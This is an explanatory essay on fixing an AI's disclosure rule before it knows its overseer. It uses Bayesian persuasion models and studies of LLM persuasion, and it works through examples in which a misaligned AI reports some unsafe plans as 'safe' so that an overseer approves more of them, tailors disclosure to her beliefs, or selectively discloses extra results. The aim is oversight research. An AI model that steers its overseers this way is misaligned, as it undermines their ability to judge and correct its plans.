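# Fixing an AI's disclosure rule before it knows the overseer's beliefs or its own stakes

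## What does it mean to fix an AI's disclosure rule in advance?

An AI system that helps a person make decisions often has information the person lacks, because it has run the simulation, read the whole codebase or drafted the plan. The person who must approve the result sees only what the AI reports. A disclosure rule determines what the AI reports, given the information it has. Fixing the rule in advance means choosing it before anyone knows who will receive the report, what that person already believes, which decision she faces and what the AI stands to gain from it.

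The worry is that an informed party can steer a less informed one without lying. It can choose which tests to run, which results to report and how much detail to give, all with the listener's particular doubts in mind. The hope is that if these choices are fixed before the AI knows what the listener believes, it cannot tailor them to her.

No single work appears to set out the whole proposal, but its parts can be found in several fields. Most of the tools come from the economic theory of persuasion, and recent work on AI alignment offers some related schemes.

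### Senders, receivers and rules

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) sets up the model that nearly all later work builds on. The sender is the informed party, here the AI or whoever chooses its disclosure rule. The receiver, here the overseer, makes the decision. The state is the fact that matters for the decision and that the overseer cannot observe. She and the sender start with the same prior, a probability for each possible state. After receiving a message, she updates by Bayes' rule to a posterior and does whatever is best for her given that posterior. The sender can influence her decision only by changing her beliefs, not by paying or threatening her.

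Here, a disclosure rule gives the probability of each message in each state. Economists write it as π(s | ω), the probability of message s when the state is ω. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, lists several names for it, including signal, signal structure, information structure and experiment. A school's grading policy is an example. The school knows each student's ability but employers see only the grade, so a school that chooses coarse grades withholds some of what it knows. Software that selects features of a case for a human to look at also follows a disclosure rule, and *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) treats such a policy as a signalling scheme in this sense.

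### An overseer approves a plan

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's running example, a prosecutor wants a conviction, and the judge knows this. Here, an AI takes the prosecutor's place and an overseer takes the judge's. The AI has drafted a plan, which the overseer must approve or reject. The state is whether the plan is safe, and both start with a prior of 0.3 that it is. The overseer scores 1 for a correct decision (approving a safe plan or rejecting an unsafe one) and 0 for a wrong one, so she approves when she thinks the probability that the plan is safe is at least 1/2. The AI scores 1 if she approves and 0 if she rejects, whether or not the plan is safe.

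If the AI sends no message, the overseer's belief that a plan is safe stays at 0.3 and she rejects every plan. She is right 70% of the time, because 70% of plans are unsafe, and the AI gets nothing. Under the full disclosure rule, the AI always reveals everything it knows about the state. She then approves exactly the safe plans, which are 30% of the total, and is never wrong.

The AI can do better for itself. Suppose it sends "safe" whenever the plan is safe, and when the plan is unsafe it sends "safe" with probability 3/7 and "unsafe" with probability 4/7. Out of 100 plans, 30 are safe and all 30 get the message "safe". Of the 70 unsafe ones, 30 get it too. An overseer who receives "safe" is therefore looking at a pool of 60 plans, half of them safe. Her posterior is exactly 1/2, and she approves. The approval rate has doubled, from 30% to 60%. (At exactly 1/2 she is indifferent, and Kamenica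 and Gentzkow assume that ties go the sender's way. Without that assumption the AI would use a probability a hair under 3/7 and lose next to nothing.)

The overseer makes no mistake here. She knows the rule, why the AI chose it, and that 70% of plans are unsafe, yet she approves 60% of all plans. Out of every 100 plans, she approves 30 safe ones and rejects 40 unsafe ones, so 70 of her decisions are correct. With no message, she would reject every plan and also be correct 70 times. The messages change her decision on 60% of plans without making her correct more often.

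The fraction 3/7 is p/(1−p) with p equal to 0.3. At this fraction, the AI calls as many unsafe plans "safe" as there are safe plans. A higher fraction would lower her posterior after "safe" below 1/2, so she would reject everything, and the AI would miss approvals it could have had if the fraction were lower. If she needed a belief of t instead of 1/2, the fraction would be p(1−t) / ((1−p)t).

Bayes' rule requires that the overseer's possible posteriors average to her prior, and here they do: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only requirement, so for any spread of posteriors with the right average, some rule produces it. The sender can then plot its own payoff against the overseer's belief to see what it gains by spreading her beliefs out. In the approval example, the plot is a step, at 0 below a belief of 1/2 and at 1 from there on. The lowest concave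 curve that lies nowhere below the step climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 1/2. Its height at the prior is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is the highest approval rate any rule can achieve. More generally, the sender does best by revealing nothing if its payoff is a concave function of the overseer's belief, and by revealing everything if the payoff is convex.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study this model with an AI as the sender. The human guesses a string of bits and tries to get as many right as possible, while the AI tries to get her to guess 1 as often as possible. With one bit, their construction reproduces the approval example. With many independent bits, the human still scores no better than she would from the prior alone when the AI uses the rule that is best for it. She can do better if the bits are correlated,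 but Yachbes and Tardos prove that her score never exceeds 3/2 of what the prior alone would give her. They also give a six-bit example where the ratio is 39/31, about 1.26. Both figures are best cases for the human, because they assume that when several rules are equally good for the AI, it uses the one that is best for her.

### What the commitment does

The AI can follow this rule without lying, even about the 30 plans in every 100 that are unsafe but reported as "safe". In the original story, the prosecutor chooses an investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) and must by law report its full outcome, so he doesn't lie. The equivalent for the AI is to choose a safety test that every safe plan passes and that three in seven unsafe plans also pass, and then report the result truthfully. The overseer knows the rule, and so knows that "safe" means "passed that test".

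The AI gives up the freedom to change its mind after seeing the state, but this commitment works in its favour. Without it, an AI that could send either word without penalty would send "safe" for every plan. The word would then carry no information, and the overseer would go back to rejecting everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that a sender who can commit gains at least as much from persuasion as it would in any alternative communication game with the same preferences and beliefs. Commitment alone therefore doesn't protect the overseer. In the standard model it is the source of the sender's power, so any protection has to come from when the sender commits and what the rule may depend on.

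Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) make the opposite assumption in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. They consider an informed AI that cannot commit at the outset to staying silent, and they note that their results on shared information do not carry over to persuasion models, where the sender can commit to a rule.

A commitment also has to cover everything the AI communicates about the matter. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) analyse a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more and pass on only the results it likes. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run, and selective disclosure could benefit the sender, no equilibrium gives the sender what it would have got under full commitment. An AI would be in much the same position if its commitment covered its formal report but not what it said in chat.

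### The order of events

The proposal to fix the rule early calls for four events in this order:

1. Someone chooses the disclosure rule.
2. The overseer's beliefs and the decision before her become known.
3. The AI's stakes, meaning what it gains or loses from each decision she might take, become known.
4. The AI observes the state and sends a message according to the rule.

In the standard model, the overseer's beliefs, the decision she faces and the sender's stakes are all set before the sender chooses its rule. The sender observes the state only after choosing. Kamenica's step-by-step account of the game starts with the sender's choice of a rule, but it takes the shared prior and both players' payoffs as already given. The proposal moves the choice of rule ahead of the prior and payoffs.

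Fixing the rule in advance could matter because the AI computed the fraction 3/7 from the overseer's prior and the belief at which she approves. Dworczak and Pavan (2020), in *Preparing for the Worst but Hoping for the Best*, make the general point that the standard approach assumes the rule's designer knows where the receivers get their information, and that its solutions are sensitive to fine details of their beliefs. In their version of the courtroom, the prior is 1/2 and the judge convicts only at a belief of 2/3 or more, so the best fraction becomes 1/2. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor is too inexperienced to know the prior, which is one of the two numbers he would need to compute the fraction.

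The sender's stakes matter just as much. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist commissions a study for a politician who wants the policy to match the state ω. The lobbyist would like the policy to be αω + (1−α)ω*, a weighted average of the state and a fixed target that his employers favour. His best rule is to disclose everything if α is above 1/2 and nothing if it is below 1/2, however extreme the target ω* is. In the standard model, he knows α when he commits to a rule.

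### An early rule can still be a tailored rule

An AI that chooses its rule early can still tailor its messages, fitting them to the overseer to move her towards the decision it prefers. The rule can include clauses such as "if the overseer is sceptical, say X; if she is trusting, say Y; if the AI gains from approval, blur the test results". Kamenica makes a related point about the prosecutor. Letting him order further tests after he sees the early results changes nothing, because he can already write those contingencies into his original plan. The AI can write contingencies about the overseer into its rule in the same way.

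Suppose the approval example has two equally likely kinds of overseer, both with a prior of 0.3 that a plan is safe. The lenient one approves a plan if her belief that it is safe reaches 1/2, and the strict one if it reaches 3/4. With the lenient overseer, the AI still does best by labelling 3/7 of unsafe plans "safe", which gets 60% of all plans approved. With the strict one, the best fraction is 1/7. Out of 100 plans, 30 safe and 10 unsafe ones then get the message "safe", so her posterior for those plans is 3/4 and she approves 40%.

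| When the AI chooses its rule | What its messages may depend on | Lenient overseer approves | Strict overseer approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| After meeting the overseer | The state only | 60% | 40% |
| Before meeting her | The state and who she is | 60% | 40% |
| Before meeting her | The state only | 40% | 40% |

An AI that chooses early but may write clauses simply writes "3/7 if she is lenient, 1/7 if she is strict" and gets exactly what it would have got by waiting. This holds well beyond the example. When the AI may write a separate clause for every overseer, it maximises its expected payoff by doing the best it can within each clause, and within each clause it faces the very problem it would have faced later on. (The argument needs the overseer to know which clause is in force. She knows her own beliefs, but she may well not know the AI's stakes, and clauses about stakes are then harder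 to separate.)

Without the clauses, the AI has to choose one fraction for both overseers. With 3/7, it would win approval for 60% of plans from the lenient overseer and none from the strict one, an average of 30% if the two are equally likely. With 1/7, it wins approval for 40% from each. So it picks 1/7, and the number of unsafe plans the lenient overseer lets through falls from 30 in every 100 plans to 10. But an AI that thought the lenient overseer more than twice as likely as the strict one would choose 3/7, so not knowing the overseer does not always lead to more disclosure.

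The table's top row shows why the proposal needs a rule that is chosen early as well as fixed. The messages in that row depend only on the state, so the rule is fixed in form, but the AI tailored it thoroughly by picking the fraction after meeting the overseer. A rule chosen early can still steer the overseer if it has clauses, so early choice alone is not enough either.

Clauses that tailor disclosure can get into a rule even if whoever chooses it cannot foresee what there will be to tailor to, so ignorance looks like weak protection against a capable system. A clause need not list particular overseers and their doubts. The single line "Work out what she believes, then send whatever is most likely to win approval" covers every overseer, including ones nobody imagined when the rule was written. The AI could also ask the overseer what she believes. Economists have studied senders who do this,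 and Kamenica uses the term "discriminatory disclosure" for rules that send different signals to receivers who report different things about themselves.

The other answer is to bar the rule from using the information, however much of it the AI comes to hold. Several related proposals contain a version of this bar, though none is quite the same. Mattsson and colleagues examine advice that is public and "recipient-independent", because the AI cannot tell whether a friend or an enemy of the person it means to help is reading. That is close to a fixed rule, but in their model the AI is well-meaning and the danger comes from who else is reading. In *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), a designer decides which attributes of a patient to show an AI before it predicts whether the patient needs treatment. More information makes an aligned AI more useful and a misaligned one more harmful. This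 designer withholds information about the patient rather than the overseer, but a bar on tailoring could also work by controlling the AI's inputs.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes a training process meant to remove the AI's stakes. The process is meant to be "consequence-invariant", which means that the effects of the system's deployed outputs never feed back into its training, so the predictor has no reason to prefer one outcome to another. An AI with no stakes would have none to write into its disclosure rule. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, instead leave the AI's preferences as they are and look for incentives under which it is honest and obedient.

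*Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) may be the closest example of AI systems committing in ignorance of the listener's aims, since a small model commits to a signalling strategy without knowing the receiver's utility function. But the receiver is a larger language model whose answers the small one is meant to improve, the two share a prior, and there is no overseer. The theory leaves open the practical questions of whether a ban on tailoring can be built into a trained model and whether anyone could check that it holds.

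### Comparing rules before the overseer is known

A fixed rule has to serve overseers who aren't yet known, so it helps to compare how informative rules are without referring to a particular overseer. David Blackwell developed the standard method in the early 1950s. Rule A is more informative than rule B if someone who saw only A's messages, and never the state, could reproduce B by adding noise to them. B is then called a "garbling" of A. Blackwell proved that this is true exactly when every decision-maker, whatever her prior and whatever she is deciding, does at least as well with A as with B.

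The rules in the approval example can be ordered from most to least informative. Changing each "unsafe" message under full disclosure to "safe" with probability 3/7, while leaving every "safe" message alone, gives the AI's original rule. The rule with probability 1/7 lies in between, since changing a third of its "unsafe" messages to "safe" gives the 3/7 rule. Any overseer would therefore accept full disclosure over the 1/7 rule, and the 1/7 rule over the 3/7 rule.

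Most pairs of rules cannot be ranked so that one is at least as useful to every overseer. A cautious rule, for example, might send "unsafe" for every unsafe plan and also for half of the safe ones. Its "safe" messages are always correct but its "unsafe" messages are not, while the reverse is true of the 3/7 rule. Neither rule is a garbling of the other, and which is more useful depends on the overseer. The original overseer, who approves a plan when her belief that it is safe is at least 1/2, makes 85% of her decisions correctly under the cautious rule and only 70% under the 3/7 rule. A second overseer has the same prior but considers blocking a safe plan nine times as bad as passing an unsafe one, so she approves at any belief of 0.1 or more. The cautious rule doesn't help her, because her belief never falls below about 0.18 and she approves every plan, as she would have with no message.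 The 3/7 rule does help her, because it lets her identify 40 plans in every 100 as certainly unsafe.

So the 3/7 rule does carry information. The rule is useless to the overseer whose prior and threshold the AI used to compute it, but a different overseer could benefit from the same messages.

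## How much steering power comes from knowing the overseer?

We can measure how much an AI gains from tailoring its disclosure rule to each overseer by comparing the approvals it could win that way with those it wins when it must use one rule for all overseers.

Suppose again that an AI wants approval for its plans and that 30 plans in every 100 are safe. The AI now faces one of three equally likely overseers. All three start with a prior of 0.3 that a plan is safe, but one approves when its belief reaches 0.4, another at 0.5 and the third at 0.7. The AI reports every safe plan as "safe", and it has to choose how many of the 70 unsafe plans to report as "safe" too.

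### Three overseers, one rule

An AI that knows which overseer it faces adds unsafe plans to the "safe" pool until the share of safe plans falls to the minimum she requires. For the 0.4 overseer, the 30 safe plans allow a pool of 30/0.4 = 75 plans, 45 of them unsafe. The pool is 30/0.5 = 60 for the 0.5 overseer and 30/0.7, or about 43, for the 0.7 overseer. Each overseer approves her whole pool, so the average approval rate is (75 + 60 + 43)/3, or about 59%.

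If the AI has to pick one pool for all three overseers, it chooses the one with 43 plans, which all three approve, for an average of 43%. With 60 plans, only the first two approve and the average is 40%. With 75, only the 0.4 overseer approves and the average is 25%. A rule with more messages wouldn't help. Parakhonyak and Sobolev (2022) prove in *Persuasion without Priors* that, against any mix of receivers, a sender in this position can do no better than with two messages, one of which it always sends when the state is good.

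| Overseer approves at | Tailored rule | Best single rule | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75% | 43% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 43% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 43% | 30% |
| Average | 59% | 43% | 30% |

Tailoring raises the approval rate by 29 percentage points compared with full disclosure, and the best single rule raises it by 13. So in this example, a little over half of the AI's steering power comes from knowing which overseer it faces.

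The single rule leaves the 0.5 and 0.4 overseers better off, but not the 0.7 overseer, because it is the rule the AI would have tailored to her anyway. Under the rule tailored to her, the 0.5 overseer makes 70 correct decisions in 100, no more than with no messages. Under the single rule, she approves 30 safe plans and about 13 unsafe ones, so about 87 of her decisions are correct. The 0.4 overseer considers blocking a safe plan 1.5 times as bad as approving an unsafe one. If those mistakes count as 1.5 and 1, hers total 45 both with no messages and under the rule tailored to her, but about 13 under the single rule.

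The AI settles on the strictest overseer's rule because it loses only some extra approvals (17 percentage points with the 0.5 overseer) if it reports too few unsafe plans as "safe", but loses every approval, including those for the safe plans, if it reports too many.

This pressure towards caution disappears if the strict overseer is rare. Suppose she turns up 10% of the time and the other two 45% each. The pool of 43 plans still wins 43% approval. The pool of 60 now wins 0.9 × 60% = 54%, and the pool of 75 wins 0.45 × 75%, or about 34%. So the AI tunes its rule to the 0.5 overseer, who is back to 70 correct decisions in 100. For the strict overseer, a "safe" message raises her belief only to 0.5, which is not enough to act on, and she rejects every plan as if she had heard nothing. Only the 0.4 overseer still learns something useful, and the cost of her mistakes falls from 45 to 30. (If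 the other two overseers stay equally likely, the AI makes this switch once the strict one's share drops below 2/7, or about 29%.)

A single rule therefore reduces the AI's steering power without eliminating it, by an amount that depends on how much the likely overseers differ. When the strict overseer is rare, tailoring would win the AI 65% approval, and giving up tailoring lowers that by 11 percentage points instead of 16. If every likely overseer approved at 0.5, giving up tailoring would not lower approval at all. An organisation that trained all its reviewers to one published standard would reveal to the AI much of what it needs to know to steer them.

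To tailor its rule to an overseer, the AI needs to know only the fraction p(1−t) / ((1−p)t), where p is her prior and t is the belief at which she approves. Parakhonyak and Sobolev call this number her "optimism". For the three overseers it is 9/14, 3/7 and 9/49. An overseer with a prior of 2/9 who approves at 0.4 has the same optimism as one with a prior of 0.3 who approves at 0.5, so the same rule suits both.

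In Parakhonyak and Sobolev's model, the receiver's prior can differ from the true odds of the good state. If the sender knows that prior, the sender's best disclosure rule is the same whatever the true odds are. Parakhonyak and Sobolev conclude that information about the receiver matters much more to the sender than information about how likely the good state is.

### What a fully informed AI leaves for the human

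Yachbes and Tardos study the opposite case, in which a single misaligned AI knows the human's prior and her exact goal. They show how much useful information she can still expect from an AI that keeps all of its steering power.

In the bit-guessing model, the human guesses the values of n bits. She scores a point for each correct guess, and the AI scores a point for each bit she guesses as 1. Each bit might record whether one component of a plan is safe.

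When the bits are independent, the overseer does no better than she would with her prior alone, because the AI can repeat the trick from the approval example on each bit. When the bits are correlated, a message about one also changes her beliefs about the others, so the AI may be unable to bring all of them to the tipping point of 1/2 at once and may have to give her some useful information.

The proof that the human cannot gain very much has two steps. The first limits the combined score of the human and the AI. She scores a point whenever she guesses a bit correctly, and the AI scores a point whenever she guesses 1. A bit that is really 0 therefore gives them exactly one point between them, while a bit that is really 1 gives them two points if she guesses 1 and none if she guesses 0. Their combined score cannot exceed n plus the number of 1s in the string, so guaranteeing the AI a high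 score also limits hers.

The second step supplies such a guarantee by having the AI draw a decoy string at random from the prior and show the human both strings without saying which is real. Each is equally likely to be the real one. Where the strings agree, she guesses the bit they share. Where they differ, the chance of a 1 is exactly 1/2, and she guesses 1 because ties go in the AI's favor. If a bit is 1 with probability p, she therefore guesses 1 with probability 2p − p². Under full disclosure the probability would be p, and no rule can raise it above the smaller of 2p and 1. The decoy always raises it at least halfway from p to this limit.

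The AI's best rule must do at least as well as the decoy. Together, the two steps show that the human can recover at most half of the gap between R₀, the number of bits she would get right from the prior alone, and a perfect score of n. She therefore gets at most (n + R₀)/2 bits right under any rule that is best for the AI. Since R₀ is always at least n/2, this is at most 3/2 times R₀, which gives the limit of 3/2.

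The bound could equal 3/2 only if every bit were a coin flip to the human. But in that case the AI could stay silent and she would guess 1 for every bit, gaining nothing, so no prior reaches 3/2. The best possible constant is still unknown. In Yachbes and Tardos's six-bit example, where the ratio is 39/31, only six strings are possible. The human would get 3.1 bits right from the prior and gets 3.9 right under the AI's best rule. On average, she guesses 1 for five of the six bits, although the string contains only 2.9 ones. Yachbes and Tardos also show that she gains little when the bits are only slightly correlated. If every string is at least 90% as likely as it would be with independent bits, she gains at most a tenth of a point per bit.

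In the approval example, an AI that knows the 0.5 overseer's threshold holds her to 70% of decisions correct. The theorem's upper bound for any human with her prior whose AI has tuned its rule to them is (1 + 0.7)/2, or 85%. When the AI doesn't know which of three equally likely overseers it faces and must use one rule for all of them, she gets 87% right, which is above that bound.

### When a model can see what its target believes

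All of this assumes an overseer who knows the AI's disclosure rule and updates by Bayes' rule, and an AI that can work out its best disclosure rule. Real people and language models may not behave this way. The closest experimental counterpart is MindGames, a game that Moore, Cooper and colleagues designed to test whether language models can plan around another agent's beliefs and desires (*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, 2025).

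In each game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose the persuader's favourite of three policy proposals. The persuader knows how each proposal affects three attributes, such as the speed of AI development or public trust. The target lacks four of these nine facts. The researchers set up the games so that the target starts out preferring one of the other proposals and would prefer the third if it knew everything. It picks the persuader's favourite only if it learns two particular facts and not the rest. The persuader cannot state anything false, so it must choose which facts to reveal.

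The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in one condition, and had to find out by asking in the other. The target was a scripted bot that answered questions truthfully and chose rationally given what it had heard. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, won 78% of games when it could see this information. Its success rate was 68 percentage points lower when it had to ask, and no longer significantly above the 10% that the researchers set as a generous estimate of chance. Human persuaders won 22% and 29% of games in the two conditions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

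This effect is far larger than the one in the three-overseer example, but the bot took everything at face value, whereas an overseer who knew the AI's rule would allow for omissions. Hiding the target's beliefs also worked only because the models failed to ask about them. The language models asked about everything the target knew and valued in at most 23% of games, compared with about 40% for people. The bot would have answered, so an AI that asked would have been back in the easy condition. o1-preview is also well behind the systems of late 2026.

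In a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a later OpenAI model, o3, and added human targets. Against the bot, as in the original study, o3 excelled when it could see the target's knowledge and values and did no better than chance when it could not. When the targets were people, o3 outperformed human persuaders whether the targets were role-playing the bot or acting on their own values, although its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the targets' mental states. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 persuaded people through rhetoric, which would not have moved the bot. If that is right, an AI can steer a human overseer to some extent without modelling her.

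### Personalised and unpersonalised persuasion

Experiments on political persuasion let the model make any argument, and usually give it only a few facts about the listener. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports 600 short online debates with 900 people, each of whom faced either GPT-4 or another person. In half the conditions, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and GPT-4 had instructions to use these facts to persuade.

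When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that participants would move towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent without the data (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). When GPT-4 didn't have the data, the odds were 22% higher, which was not a statistically significant difference. Human opponents did no better with the data than without it.

The 81% figure compares a personalised AI with an unpersonalised human, so it combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of using GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of personalisation. The original article reported a significant difference between those two conditions, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced that claim to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 49% increase in the odds (confidence interval −3% to 128%, p = 0.07), which is compatible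 with a large benefit from personalisation and also with none.

Larger experiments can pin the effect down better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had almost 77,000 British adults take part in three studies, in which language models tried to persuade them on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways:

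- They added the participant's initial rating, and her own explanation of it, to the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on conversations that included this information, along with details such as age, party and political knowledge.
- They trained a second model on the same kinds of data to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies.

Across the three studies, personalising the model's arguments to the listener added 0.43 points to their persuasive effect on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any study. The average persuasive effect across conditions was 9.4 points, so personalisation accounts for less than a twentieth of it. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to draw out the listener's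 views before arguing did worse than the basic instruction, and so did telling it to frame its case around her moral values.

Smaller studies of written messages have had mixed results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 messages tailored to individual users and untailored ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with other researchers' warning against reading too much into this result, and noted that they had described it as a possible lower bound on what models could do. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

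*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) found that tailoring did sometimes help. In two experiments with about 650 people each, participants read six charity appeals styled as social media posts and could give away part of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the appeals and people wrote the rest. Some were generic, some matched the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some matched a different kind of reader. Personalisation helped in the second experiment, but the clear effect in the first was a penalty for appeals aimed at the wrong kind of reader. The AI in the approval example suffers a similar penalty when it tunes its rule to the wrong overseer, although the mechanism is surely different.

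Telling an overseer that the AI has tailored a message to her may not remove the persuasive advantage of tailoring. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings on political adverts matched to people's personalities. Even with the warnings, the matched adverts were more persuasive than unmatched ones.

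There is still little evidence about this widely discussed risk. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly implemented personalisation.

### Why an overseer may be easier to tailor to

These experiments suggest that facts about a listener's background add little to a model's persuasiveness, but that doesn't mean tailoring adds little to an AI's power over its overseer.

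One reason is that the experiments mostly gave the models the wrong kind of information. In the theory, steering power depends on how far the overseer's current belief is from the point at which she would approve, and her age and party are poor guides to that distance. MindGames supplied the target's actual knowledge and values, and the effect was very large. The first method used by Hackenburg and colleagues included each participant's starting opinion and reasons but still added less than a point. However, those participants were moving a slider on a political question, with no threshold to cross, whereas a small change in belief can flip an overseer's decision to approve or reject.

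Even without a profile of the listener, the model in the unpersonalised conversations read everything she typed and could adapt to it, so it was not following a fixed rule. The comparison therefore measures the value of having a profile in advance and does not measure the value of adapting during the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message from the same model. Adaptation might explain some of that difference, but so might the extra time and the larger number of arguments.

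The participants also differ from the people who would oversee an AI, since they were mostly members of the public with no professional responsibility for the answer. The models were instructed to persuade them and were free to make false claims, which they often did, whereas the AI in the theory of disclosure steers with true ones.

The number of claims an AI makes seems to affect persuasion much more than who is listening does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points on the same 100-point scale. When the researchers held the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it vanished. Accurate and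 inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were poor at telling them apart. Most of the AI's effect faded after five to ten months, from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that would be little help to an overseer who has to approve a plan the day she reads it.

Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned AI could try to persuade its auditors. If its main advantage is the number of claims it can make, a ban on tailoring them to the overseer would leave most of that advantage in place. A fixed rule can let the AI send every overseer the same 37 true claims, all chosen because they favour approving its plan. To prevent that, the rule would also have to control how many claims the AI makes and require it to include those that count against the plan.

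## Does an AI that does not know its overseer disclose more?

An AI that doesn't know its overseer may disclose everything, or it may report more unsafe plans as "safe" than it would if it knew her. Which it does depends on what the AI doesn't know and on how it chooses a disclosure rule when it can't assign probabilities to the possibilities.

In the three-overseer example, the AI knew how likely each overseer was and maximised its average approval rate. Most economists who study "robust persuasion" assume the sender lacks even these probabilities and chooses its rule by one of two other criteria. A worst-case sender picks the rule whose lowest possible payoff is highest. A regret-minimising sender compares each rule's payoff with what it could have got had it known the receiver, and picks the rule whose largest possible shortfall is smallest.

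### When the overseer may have another source

A sender that wants to maximize its worst-case payoff does best with full disclosure if it has no idea what else the receiver may have learned. Hu and Weng (2018) prove this in *Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* for a sender and receiver who start with the same prior. The sender knows neither how good the receiver's private source of information is nor what she has learned from it. A school writing a transcript is in this position if it doesn't know which of a student's other activities an employer has seen.

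The receiver's private source might reveal the state completely, in which case nothing the sender does makes any difference. So no rule can guarantee the sender more than the payoff from a receiver who knows the state. Full disclosure always gives the sender exactly this payoff, because once the receiver has learned the state from the sender, her own source adds nothing.

In the approval example, the overseer approves any plan she thinks is at least 50% likely to be safe. Full disclosure gets the AI 30 approvals per 100 plans, whatever else she knows. Suppose the AI instead reports one in seven unsafe plans as "safe", so that its "safe" pool contains 30 safe plans and 10 unsafe ones. If she has no other source of information, she approves all 40. But if another source has already cleared 21 of the safe plans, the remaining pool contains 9 safe plans and 10 unsafe ones, and she rejects them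 all. The AI then gets only 21 approvals, compared with 30 under full disclosure.

Each unsafe plan the AI adds to the pool therefore gets it one more approval if the overseer has no other source, and one fewer if she has the most damaging source. Under the original rule, which reports three in seven unsafe plans as "safe", the pool contains 30 safe plans and 30 unsafe ones. If another source confirms that just one of the safe plans is safe, she rejects the other 59.

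Other rules are sometimes tied with full disclosure for best. If the receiver would choose the sender's least favourite action whenever she knew the state, the sender can guarantee itself the same payoff by staying silent.

The AI discloses much less if it knows roughly what the overseer has learned. Suppose it knows that her source leaves her with a belief between 0.29 and 0.31. The 3/7 rule still guarantees nothing, because it persuades her only if her belief is at least 0.3, which could be slightly above her actual belief nearly all the time. But the AI can compute the fraction for a belief of 0.29 instead. It then reports about 41% of unsafe plans as "safe" rather than 43%, and she approves about 59% of all plans whatever her source is. Hu and Weng prove that, for almost all payoffs, as the range of the receiver's possible beliefs narrows, the sender's guarantee approaches what it would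 get if she had no private source.

A worst-case sender also does not always prepare for the most sceptical belief in the range. In Hu and Weng's example with two states and two actions, it does so if the shared prior is below a cutoff. Above the cutoff, it stops trying to persuade the receiver when her private belief is low so that it can persuade her more often when her belief is high.

### The prosecutor and the surprise witness

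With more than two states, a worst-case sender can often withhold some information without weakening its guarantee. Dworczak and Pavan show this with a version of the courtroom example in which a defendant is innocent with probability 1/2, guilty of a misdemeanour with probability 1/4 and guilty of a felony with probability 1/4. The judge convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 2/3. She gives the maximum sentence if she thinks a felony is at least as likely as a misdemeanour. Otherwise, the sentence falls linearly towards the minimum as the probability of a felony, given guilt, decreases. The prosecutor wants the longest expected sentence.

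Suppose there are 100 defendants, and sentences run from 2 to 10 years. If the judge hears only from the prosecutor, the prosecutor's best rule is to say "guilty" for all 50 guilty defendants and for half of the 50 innocent ones. The "guilty" group contains 25 innocent people, 25 who committed misdemeanours and 25 who committed felonies. The judge believes each person in this group has exactly a 2/3 chance of being guilty and that the two crimes are equally likely, so she gives all 75 the maximum sentence. The average sentence over all 100 defendants is 7.5 years.

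Suppose the judge may call a witness whom the prosecutor knows nothing about. If the witness identifies one of the 25 felons, 74 people remain in the "guilty" group, and 49 of them (66.2%) are guilty. This is just under 2/3, so the judge acquits all 74. With more defendants, the witness could have the same effect by exposing an even smaller share of the felons, so the rule that looked best guarantees the prosecutor nothing.

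Full disclosure is safe because it leaves the witness nothing to add. The 25 people guilty of a misdemeanour get 2 years each and the 25 felons get 10, for an average of 3 years across all 100 defendants. But the prosecutor does better by revealing who is innocent and saying only "guilty" about everyone else. If no witness appears, all 50 guilty defendants get 10 years and the average is 5. The most a hostile witness can do is separate the felonies from the misdemeanours, which brings the average back down to 3.

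| Prosecutor's rule | Average sentence with no witness | Average sentence with the most damaging witness |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule if there is no witness | 7.5 years | 0 years |
| Full disclosure | 3 years | 3 years |
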